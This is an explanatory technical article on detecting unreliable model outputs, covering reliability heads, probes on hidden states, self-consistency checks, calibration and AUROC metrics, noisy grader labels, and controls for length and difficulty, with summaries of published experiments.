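# Reliability heads and self-compatibility checks: detecting when a model's output should not be trusted

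## What makes an output unreliable, and how is a detector judged?

Failure detection in machine learning is the task of deciding whether to trust each individual output of a model. It matters because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and the model replies "Sydney", adds a sentence about the harbour, and gives its confidence as 99 out of 100. The capital is Canberra, but a reader who doesn't already know that can't tell from the reply that it is wrong.

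Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, measured how often this happens with the roughly 3-billion-parameter language model that Apple ships on its devices and opens to app developers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, and 67.9% of its answers were wrong at a confidence of 80 or more. They also trained a classifier to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones using fifteen features visible to a user in a single reply, such as length, readability and hedging words. The classifier did barely better than chance. The model is small by current standards, and they do not claim that the same rates hold for other models.

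Any warning therefore has to come from something other than how the reply reads. A reliability head is a small predictor that estimates the probability that an output is correct. Developers train it on outputs already graded for correctness, and its input is usually the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network computes at each layer and token position. The simplest kind, usually a linear function of a hidden state, is called a probe. A self-consistency check runs the model several times on the same input and tests whether the answers agree. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia five times and answers "Sydney" twice, "Canberra" twice and "Melbourne" once, the disagreement is a reason to doubt its answer. A self-compatibility check runs the model on different but related inputs and tests whether the outputs could all be true at once. For example, if the model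 answers that the capital is Sydney, that the Australian parliament is in Canberra, and that the parliament sits in the capital, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) coined the term "self-compatibility" in *Self-Compatibility* for use in causal discovery, the inference of cause and effect from data. Elsewhere the same idea is called logical consistency or cross-question consistency. Here the term applies more broadly, to any model whose outputs on related inputs can be compared.

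### Wrong, out of distribution, uncertain

An output can be wrong, an input can be out of distribution (unlike the model's training data), and a model can be uncertain (spreading its probability over several answers). These conditions often occur together, and much of the literature uses one as a stand-in for another, but each also occurs alone.

A network can misclassify ordinary inputs while assigning high probability to its wrong answers. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, and tested it on other images from the same collection. The network misclassified 1.69% of them and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 86%.

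A model's output can be correct even when the input is out of distribution. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and receives a picture of an ape breed missing from its training data. If the classifier outputs "ape" with high probability, its output is correct although the breed was unfamiliar.

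A classifier can be uncertain about an image even when it comes from the same distribution as the training data. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with one official label per image, show several things. For a photograph of a desk, a classifier may divide its probability between "keyboard" and "mouse" and still rank the official label first. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that image models were much more uncertain on such pictures than on the rest of ImageNet. A classifier can also be confident about an image unlike anything it was trained on. The paper gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. It can only output "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that distinguish the two animals. In tests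 of 14 models, with thresholds that kept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, scores based on the models' uncertainty still let through, on average, more than 60% of the images from outside ImageNet.

The distinction determines what counts as success for a detector. Jaeger's group complain that much work on out-of-distribution detection claims to catch a classifier's failures but tests detectors against an "outlier label" (whether the input is foreign) instead of a "failure label" (whether the prediction is wrong). Under the outlier label, a detector is scored as correct when it accepts an ordinary image that the classifier got wrong, or rejects the unfamiliar ape that the classifier got right.

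One remedy is to score how familiar the input is and how likely the prediction is to be correct, with a separate threshold for each. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if both scores pass. Their experiment shows why a single score can mislead. They trained the same small network twice on photographs in 100 classes, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at recognising digit images as unfamiliar but worse at separating its own errors from its correct answers on ordinary photographs.

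A reliability head has its own training set, usually far smaller than the model's, so an input can resemble the model's training data without resembling the head's.

### Ranking, calibration and coverage

A detector gives each output a score, and a higher score should mean that the output is more likely to be correct. The commonest measure of how well it does so is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct outputs that the detector accepts against the share of incorrect ones that it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area has a simpler reading. If S is the score of a randomly chosen correct output and E the score of a randomly chosen incorrect one, then

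AUROC = P(S > E),

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The stated confidence of Apple's model had an AUROC of 0.47 on factual questions, so it carried no usable information about which answers were right.

Calibration depends on the values of the scores, not just their order, which is all that AUROC measures. If a detector is well calibrated, 70% of the outputs it scores at 0.7 are correct, and likewise at every other score. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups outputs into bins by score and averages the gaps between each bin's average score and its share of correct outputs, weighting each bin by its size. For Apple's model it was 70 percentage points, though Pandey and colleagues regard that figure as partly mechanical, since a confidence stuck near 99 is far above accuracy whenever accuracy is low.

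The Brier score compresses everything into one number. With p for the predicted probability that output i is correct, and y equal to 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, it is the average squared miss over N outputs:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A perfect Brier score is zero. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Jaeger and colleagues point out that rules of this family mix ranking with calibration. An invented example shows that the Brier score can therefore favor a detector that cannot find errors over one that can. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Detector A scores every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it gives wrong answers a 98% chance of being correct, and its Brier score is about 0.19. Detector B scores every answer 0.80. It is perfectly calibrated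 and has a better Brier score of 0.16, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

Real detectors show a milder form of the same thing. On MNIST, the network's top probability ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97, even though it still averaged 86% on the wrong answers.

Detector A is easy to fix, because anyone with some graded examples can learn to read 0.98 as "wrong". Relabelling the scale cannot help detector B, which gives right and wrong answers the same score. Standard recalibration methods mostly stretch or squeeze the scale. For example, temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) say in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that this does not change the ranking.

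That is exactly true with two classes and only roughly true with more. For example, one input may have two classes with probability 0.5 each, while another has a top class with probability 0.4 and ten others with 0.06 each. A temperature of one half squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The first input's top probability stays at 0.5 and the second's rises to about 0.82, so the second input now ranks above the first. This reordering is a side effect, because the temperature is not chosen to rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, Rabanser (2025) also concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

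When a system can abstain, its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold for answering usually lowers both. Pandey's group drew five answers per question from Apple's model and withheld the reply when the samples disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, accuracy rose from 42.7% (44 right, 59 wrong) to 82.8% (24 right, 5 wrong), at a coverage of 28.2%. The system withheld 54 wrong answers but also 20 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is, so an accuracy figure for a system that abstains means little without its coverage. Researchers who want a single figure average the selective risk over all levels of coverage. In the two-threshold scheme of Li, Sha and colleagues, coverage counts only in-distribution inputs, and every out-of-distribution input that the system accepts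 counts as an error.

### How many flags are right

None of these measures gives the share of flagged answers that are wrong, which is the figure a person reading those answers would most want. That share depends on how common errors are.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a detector flags 150 of the wrong answers and 80 of the 800 correct ones. It catches 75% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct answers. Of the 230 flagged answers, 65% are wrong. The system keeps the other 770 answers, 720 of them correct, so accuracy rises from 80% to 93.5%. If the same detector is used on a better model, with only 40 wrong answers in 1,000, and both rates stay the same, it flags 30 wrong answers and 96 correct ones, so only 24% of the flagged answers are wrong.

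| | 200 wrong of 1,000 | 40 wrong of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 150 | 30 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 | 96 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 24% |
| Answers kept | 770 | 874 |
| Accuracy before and after | 80%, 93.5% | 96%, 98.9% |

Three in four flags are now false alarms, although the detector is no worse. AUROC would not reflect this change, because a detector that outputs only "flag" or "keep" at these rates has an AUROC of 0.825 in both columns.

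Hendrycks and Gimpel anticipated this problem and reported a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of flags that are correct as the detector catches more of the errors. Their digit network, with a 1.69% error rate, had an AUROC of 0.97 but an area of only 0.48 for detecting errors. A network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, with a 20.7% error rate, had a lower AUROC (0.87) but a higher area (0.62). Anyone who plans to act on flags needs to know the error rate of the model in use before relying on an AUROC measured elsewhere.

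### The softmax baseline and the first error predictors

The detector behind those figures is the simplest one available for a classifier. The last step of most classifiers is the softmax, which exponentiates the network's raw scores and rescales them to sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of the resulting probabilities as the detector's score. They knew that this probability could not be taken at face value, since their digit network gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But real digits mostly scored higher, and the detector still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. It also worked, with varying success, on film reviews, news topics and part-of-speech tagging.

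An obvious next step was to train a second predictor on the first one's mistakes, an idea older than deep learning. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, trace it to work on other kinds of classifier from 1995 onwards, and machine translation had a version by 2004. For neural networks, *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2018) describes a design close to today's reliability heads. A linear probe at each layer predicts the class label from that layer's output alone, and another model uses all the probes' predictions to estimate the probability that the network's final answer is correct.

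ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues published a year later, is the best known of these early networks. The top softmax probability is high even when the answer is wrong, because it is by definition the largest of the set. The probability that the classifier gives to the true class is a better indicator of whether the answer is right. If it exceeds one half, the answer must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. Some other class must have a higher probability if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, so the answer must be wrong. The true class is unknown at the moment of use, so Corbière and colleagues froze the classifier and trained a small five-layer network to predict this probability from the classifier's internal features.

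The gains over the softmax baseline were consistent but small in AUROC, ranging from 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points across six combinations of dataset and network. The area under the precision-recall curve for errors improved more, from 37.7% to 57.4% on the simplest digit network but only from 72.0% to 73.7% on photographs in 100 classes. Learning to detect errors was difficult throughout because a good classifier makes few mistakes for a second network to learn from.

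Later comparisons were less favourable to ConfidNet. Jaeger's group tested it and methods from several neighbouring fields on a wide range of image shifts, and the plain softmax score did best overall. Qiu and Miikkulainen compared eight methods on 125 mostly small datasets. ConfidNet's average rank by AUROC was about sixth, and the softmax baseline's was just under third. Their own method, which learns a correction to the softmax score instead of replacing it, ranked first, though they were testing a rival's design against their own. Still, a trained error predictor did worse in two independent comparisons than a score the classifier already produces, which is a good reason to insist on that baseline.

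This baseline is harder to get for a language model. An answer spans many tokens and can be worded in many equally good ways, so no single softmax value gives the probability that it is correct. Some interfaces, including Apple's, do not expose the probabilities at all. Developers with access to the network's internals can use a trained predictor instead. For example, *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a classifier that computes a confidence between 0 and 1 that the output is correct from the activations of selected attention heads, the components that move information between token positions.

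## How is a reliability head built, and how well does it work?

Most reliability heads for language models are variations on logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. To build one, developers need a model whose hidden states they can read, a set of questions with known answers, and a way to grade the model's replies.

### The recipe

Developers first run the model on several thousand questions and save its answers. They grade each answer, labeling it y = 1 if correct and y = 0 if not. They also save a hidden state h for each answer, such as the vector that a middle layer computes at the answer's last token. In a model with about 7 billion parameters, that vector typically holds about 4,000 numbers.

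They then fit a predictor. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is the vector of weights and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a total of 2 gives p ≈ 0.88. Training searches for the w and b that minimize the cross-entropy loss over N graded answers:

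L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

Only one of the two terms in the cross-entropy loss counts for any given answer. For a correct answer, the loss is −log p, where p is the probe's probability that the answer is correct. This is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. A probe with thousands of weights and few graded answers to train on can fit chance patterns in its training set, so developers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit this.

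The resulting probabilities are often too high or too low on new answers. To correct them, developers can fit two more numbers, a and c, on graded answers that they kept out of training:

p′ = σ(a(w·h + b) + c).

This correction leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged as long as a is positive. It matters most when the error rate in use differs from the error rate in training. Suppose developers train a head on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and then use it on a model that is right 90% of the time. The head gives a score of 0.5 to a hidden state that is equally typical of right and wrong answers, but in use, an answer with that hidden state has a 90% chance of being right.

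Finally, developers choose a threshold below which the system withholds or flags the answer. If showing a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as withholding a right one, the system should answer only when p is above 0.9. This rule needs calibrated probabilities. Without them, developers can still try different thresholds on the held-out answers and pick one that gives an acceptable error rate and coverage. The held-out answers should come from different questions than the training answers, or the head may do well just by recognizing the questions.

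### The first heads for language models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested both a prompting method and a training method on Anthropic language models of up to 52 billion parameters. In the prompting method, P(True), they showed the model a question and one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". These probabilities were poorly calibrated until they added worked examples to the prompt. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped on short-answer tasks.

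In the training method, P(IK), where IK is short for "I know", the researchers added an extra output to the network and fine-tuned the whole model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times labelled "know" and 10 times labelled "don't know", so the best possible prediction was two thirds. On new trivia questions the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864, though it did much worse on some other tasks. P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

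Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model unchanged and trained a separate classifier on its hidden states. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and ran them through OPT and Llama 2 models of about 7 billion parameters each. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Averaged over topics, it labelled 71% of statements correctly using OPT's hidden states and 83% using Llama 2's. When OPT itself was asked whether the statements were true, it was right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

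Those statements came mostly from reference tables, which makes the test easier than judging a model's own output. When Azaria and Mitchell tested the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, its best AUROC was 0.76, and its accuracy was only 64% because it labelled too many sentences true. After they used 30% of the sentences to choose a higher threshold, averaging 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. GPT-4, a much stronger model, labelled 84% of the sentences correctly from their text alone. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a classifier trained only on affirmative statements, as this one was, fails on negated ones.

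### Design choices and their costs

A head can read the model's state before the answer, at the end of the answer, or throughout the generation. P(IK) reads it before the answer, so a system can pass a hard question to a stronger model without first generating a bad answer. But P(IK) gives every answer to the same question the same score. If a model answers a question correctly 20 times out of 30, P(IK) can at best give all 30 answers a score of two thirds, which doesn't identify the ten wrong ones. A high success rate also may not reflect knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, an AI researcher, with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, where a random guess is right about three quarters of the time.

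Reading at the end of the answer gives a score for that particular answer and requires saving only one vector. But that vector may contain little information about a mistake made thousands of tokens earlier. Reading the whole generation avoids this problem but requires a larger head and a way to compress answers of different lengths.

The best layer varies between models and tasks. On Llama 2, which has 32 layers, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked best with the 16th. On OPT, which also has 32, the 20th was best for the collected statements (71%, against 64% for the last layer), but the 28th was best for sentences OPT generated. Developers therefore usually try several layers. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tries six and reports the best for each combination of model and probe. Picking the layer with the highest score on the test examples makes a head look better than it is, because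 some of the differences between layers are due to chance. *LUMOS* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer on a separate development set.

The predictor can be a linear probe, a small neural network, or a modified copy of the language model. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters. Azaria and Mitchell's network, with three hidden layers, has about 1.1 million, far more than the number of statements they trained it on. To check whether it was just memorizing the statements, they shuffled the labels at random and trained it again. Its accuracy on the training data was 62.5% with shuffled labels and 86.4% with the real ones, so the real labels must have followed some pattern in the hidden states.

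An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to the language model itself. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) describes Calibration-Tuning, which trains an adapter to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Unlike a separate head, an adapter can change how the network processes the text, but this may damage the model's ability to generate text. Calibration-Tuning therefore adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs, and computing it can take a lot of memory when answers are long.

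These experiments used from about 5,000 graded examples, for each of Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, to tens of thousands for more recent heads. As with ConfidNet, there are often too few wrong answers to train on. If a model errs 4% of the time, developers have to grade about 25,000 answers to collect 1,000 wrong ones. Choosing harder questions reduces the grading, but those questions then differ from the ones the system will face.

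### Gnosis

In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built a head called Gnosis that reads the whole generation. They trained and tested it on open-weight models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the largest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

Gnosis uses the last layer's hidden state at every token of the question and answer. It also uses attention maps, which are square tables of how strongly an attention head draws on each token when it processes another. Since answers can run to thousands of tokens, Gnosis first shrinks these inputs to a fixed size, pooling the hidden states into 192 positions and each attention map into a 256-by-256 grid.

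Two small networks process the compressed inputs. One extracts patterns from neighbouring positions in the shortened sequence of hidden states, then combines all the positions into one vector. The other summarizes each attention map with a small image-recognition network and a set of fixed statistics, such as how widely the attention spreads and how much of it stays near the current token. It arranges these summaries by layer and attention head and combines them into a second vector. A final network takes both vectors and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters, and Ghasemabadi and Niu train it with the cross-entropy loss given above while keeping the language model frozen.

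For training data, they had each model answer about 14,000 competition maths problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once. They automatically compared the final answers with reference answers and discarded outputs without a valid final answer. For gpt-oss-20B, generating the answers and training the head took about 12 hours on two data-centre GPUs and cost about $25.

They compared Gnosis with three outside judges. Two were 8-billion-parameter reward models, which are networks trained to score the quality of answers. The third was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a proprietary language model, which they prompted to score each answer between 0 and 1. The table shows each method's AUROC on new trivia questions and includes only the reward model that did better on average. The last column is for a score that needs no training and is based on how evenly the model spread its probability over possible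 next tokens.

| Model that answered | Gnosis | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork reward model | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

On competition maths, Gnosis scored between 0.93 and 0.96 for the three smaller models in the table. For gpt-oss-20B it scored 0.85, below Gemini's 0.92.

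These comparisons favour Gnosis because it had trained on graded maths and trivia answers from the model it was judging, and the outside judges had not. MMLU-Pro, a collection of academic multiple-choice questions that Gnosis had not trained on, is a fairer test, and its advantage was smaller there. It beat Gemini by 0.80 to 0.76 on Qwen3 1.7B and by 0.74 to 0.67 on Qwen3 4B Instruct, but lost by 0.75 to 0.78 on gpt-oss-20B. Stronger judges than Gemini 2.5 Pro are now available and may do better. Still, in a more recent comparison in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a trained detector called the Latent Critic had a higher AUROC than an external judge in all four groups of outputs sorted by length, scoring 0.955 to 0.980 against 0.894 to 0.968.

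Gnosis also took only about 25 milliseconds to judge an answer, whether the maximum length was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, while the reward model took 0.9 and 2.5 seconds respectively. However, the processing time is fixed only after the attention maps are compressed. A full map for 12,000 tokens has 144 million cells, which a system has to compute before Gnosis can compress them.

Ghasemabadi and Niu also tested how much Gnosis gains from reading the whole generation. On Qwen3 1.7B, a small network that read only the final answer token had an AUROC of 0.86 on maths, 0.71 on trivia and 0.69 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.95, 0.87 and 0.80 for Gnosis. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens wasn't enough to get this gain, since a small network trained on the average scored 0.82, while the full hidden-state part of Gnosis scored 0.92. On trivia, the hidden states alone did as well as the complete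 head. The attention maps helped more on maths, where either input alone scored 0.92 and the two together scored 0.95.

A head trained on a small model could also judge larger models in the same family. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B and used it, without further training, to score answers from the 4B Thinking and 8B models. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 below that of heads trained on the larger models. The loss in calibration was larger. On maths answers from the 4B model, the expected calibration error was 0.18 for the transferred head and 0.05 for a head trained on the 4B model. A developer who reuses a head this way should therefore recalibrate it on graded answers from the larger model. Transfer worked less well between models that write differently, such as one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly. Ghasemabadi and Niu do not expect Gnosis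 to work as a universal judge.

Gnosis was trained only on complete answers, but it could also detect failure partway through. On maths and trivia, it came close to its best accuracy after 40% of the generation. A system could use this to stop a failing attempt early or hand the question to a stronger model. Because an answer's length isn't known until the model finishes writing, the system would need a rule based on the number of tokens so far. It would also sometimes stop an attempt when the model was about to correct its mistake.

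All of these scores exclude responses with no valid final answer. This removed few responses for most models, but Qwen3 8B gave no valid answer to 36% of the maths problems.

### Adding token-level uncertainty

Gnosis learns for itself which parts of the generation matter. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, instead used the model's uncertainty about each token to decide which hidden states a simple probe should read. (They first released the paper in August 2025.) Their measure of uncertainty uses the network's raw scores for possible next tokens, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest raw scores, then

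uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1).

This measure can distinguish cases that probabilities cannot. If the top two tokens both have raw scores of 4, they split their combined probability equally, and the same is true if both scores are 9. With K = 2, however, the uncertainty is 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Zhou and colleagues interpret high raw scores as a sign that the model has more evidence for its prediction. They call this measure epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from a lack of knowledge.

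They picked the most or least uncertain tokens in each answer, averaged their hidden states, and trained a logistic regression on these averages. They tested it on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and three question sets: TriviaQA, a maths set, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC for each set, averaged over the three models.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Maths |
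|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Asking the model, P(True) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Token uncertainty alone | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Probe on averaged tokens | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Probes clearly helped on TruthfulQA and maths, but on TriviaQA they did hardly better than the average log-probability, which needs no training. Choosing tokens by uncertainty was no better on average than reading the last token, although it helped one model, Fanar, on all three sets. The comparison also favoured the averaged probe, because Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the tokens and reported the best one.

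They also tested a probe on just the tokens that state the answer, such as "Canberra" in a full sentence, but it did not do better overall either. They found those tokens with another language model that was given the correct answer, which would not be available in real use.

A separate experiment shows that uncertainty alone is most misleading when false text leads a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues asked questions from two other collections with no added text, with a correct supporting passage, or with a passage that a language model had rewritten to mislead. They sampled 15 answers each time. Correct passages made the models more accurate and less uncertain. On questions that a model mostly got right on its own but mostly got wrong after reading a misleading passage, the uncertainty of the three models stayed low or fell, most strongly in Gemma3-12B,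 whereas a useful warning signal would have risen. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B read that an invented "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election, it named him as president, with higher raw scores than it had given to its answer without the passage.

This is a serious problem for systems that add retrieved documents to the prompt, because a bad document can produce a wrong answer and remove the usual sign of doubt. A probe on hidden states might still detect such errors, but the AUROC figures in the table don't show whether it does, because they come from questions without added passages.

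### When the training labels are wrong

A head learns to predict the grader's labels, which are not always correct. Kadavath and colleagues graded trivia answers by comparing strings of text, and Zhou and colleagues used a language model. Some statements are hard even for people to judge. Azaria and Mitchell note that "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" is true in winter, but all three of their human judges marked it as false.

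The effect on the head depends on whether the grading errors are random. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects a share α of correct answers and wrongly accepts a share β of incorrect ones. If an answer has a true probability p of being correct, then the probability that the grader labels it correct is

q = (1 − α)p + β(1 − p),

and with enough data, the head learns q instead of p. If α and β are both 0.15 for every kind of answer, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.78, and 0.1 becomes 0.22. The scores are squeezed together but their order is unchanged.

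The order of the answers' scores can change if the grader makes more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others. Say a grader rejects 60% of correct answers written as full sentences but makes no other mistakes. A full-sentence answer with a 0.9 probability of being correct then scores 0.36, which is lower than the 0.5 score of a one-word answer with a 0.5 probability of being correct. Recalibrating on held-out answers won't fix this if the same grader labelled them.

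ROUGE, a common automatic grader, makes this kind of mistake. It measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order, and penalizes extra words. Researchers often count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong, while "Not Canberra" scores 0.67 and counts as right.

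Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared labels from ROUGE and a language-model judge with human judgements. Three people checked 200 answers from the language model Mistral, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The reviewers agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels and 74% of the judge's. Both shares would probably be higher in an ordinary sample with fewer disputed answers.

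Janiak and colleagues then scored several existing error detectors against both sets of labels. One detector used the average probability the model gave its tokens. Its AUROC on Mistral's answers to a set of Google search questions was 0.85 with ROUGE labels and 0.58 with the judge's labels. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. A few scores rose, mainly for the other model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B. None of these detectors had trained on the labels, so the drops came entirely from the change of grader. A head trained on ROUGE labels could also learn to predict ROUGE's mistakes.

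*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that detectors fine-tuned on data with 15% wrong labels did worse on correctly labelled test data. Whether the wrong labels were random or concentrated on particular kinds of example made no significant difference. The formula above assumes unlimited data, but in a limited training set, random errors can hurt by making the pattern harder to find.

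Errors in the test labels can make a reliability head look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that when a detector and a grader share a bias, such as a preference for short answers, the measured AUROC is consistently wrong, and more test data does not fix it. A head trained and tested with the same flawed grader can therefore score well by reproducing the grader's mistakes.

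Using a language model as the grader seems to reduce the problem. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that switching to a judge that marked fewer answers as wrong did not change how the detectors compared. Two judges can still make the same mistakes, so developers should also have people grade a few hundred answers and compute the grader's error rates separately for short and long answers. A single overall rate would hide differences between the two that can change a head's ranking.

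## Does a reliability head read correctness or something that goes with it?

A high AUROC shows that a head's scores correlate with correctness, but many other things do too. Models make more mistakes on hard questions, long prompts and certain task formats, and a head could learn to detect any of these. It could also learn to detect whether the model would give the same answer again, whether or not that answer is correct.

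A head that detects only whether a question is hard can still predict correctness better than chance. Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 easy questions and 50% of 500 hard ones right. A head that gives all the easy questions one score and all the hard ones a lower score has an AUROC of 0.74. But like P(IK), it gives every answer to the same question the same score, and it does no better than chance on a set of equally hard questions.

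### Controls for length and difficulty

The simplest control is to train a baseline predictor on only the features that the head might be using in place of correctness, such as prompt length, and compare its AUROC with the head's. Researchers can also train a predictor on those features and the hidden states together to see how much the hidden states add.

Another control, called residualising, removes the linear effect of length from the hidden state. For each number hⱼ in the hidden state, researchers fit a straight line that predicts it from the prompt length ℓ, and subtract the prediction:

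h̃ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼℓ).

They then train the head on what is left. On the training data, no weighted sum of these leftover numbers correlates with length. A head could still use a nonlinear relationship with length, for example if one of the numbers jumps when the prompt passes 1,000 tokens.

The strictest control for difficulty compares answers to the same question. Researchers sample several answers, pair each right one with each wrong one, and count how often the head scores the right one higher. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt and so the same difficulty, which means a head that relies only on the prompt or its difficulty gets 50%. The test works only for heads that read at least part of the answer, and only on questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

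In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a length baseline and residualising to test a reliability head on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model attempted 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and 40.1% of its first attempts passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The head was a logistic regression on a compressed version of the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. In each of 50 runs, Di Cicco chose the layer and trained the head using only a random 80% of the tasks, then tested the head on the rest.

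The head's average AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a linear predictor that used only prompt length. After residualising against prompt length, the head still scored 0.842. Three kinds of nonlinear length predictor did no better than the linear one, so a nonlinear relationship with length probably doesn't explain the gap.

Task difficulty might explain the result, though. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard tiers, and a head that recognized the tier could do well without detecting anything else. Di Cicco controlled only for length. The model also had to finish within 1,024 tokens, so the head may partly detect tasks that need long programs. The reported margin of error, about 0.01, measures variation across different splits of the same 444 tasks, so it understates the uncertainty about new tasks.

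*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did control for difficulty. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In each logic puzzle, it had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The puzzle generator sets how many rules a proof must apply, which provides a measure of difficulty.

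In earlier versions of the study, the head read all the text before the final-answer line. Kirin then found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the head might have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one. A set of school maths questions had a different problem. When Kirin limited answers to 224 tokens, only 60.6% counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong had run out of space, so a head trained on those labels would partly learn to predict long answers.

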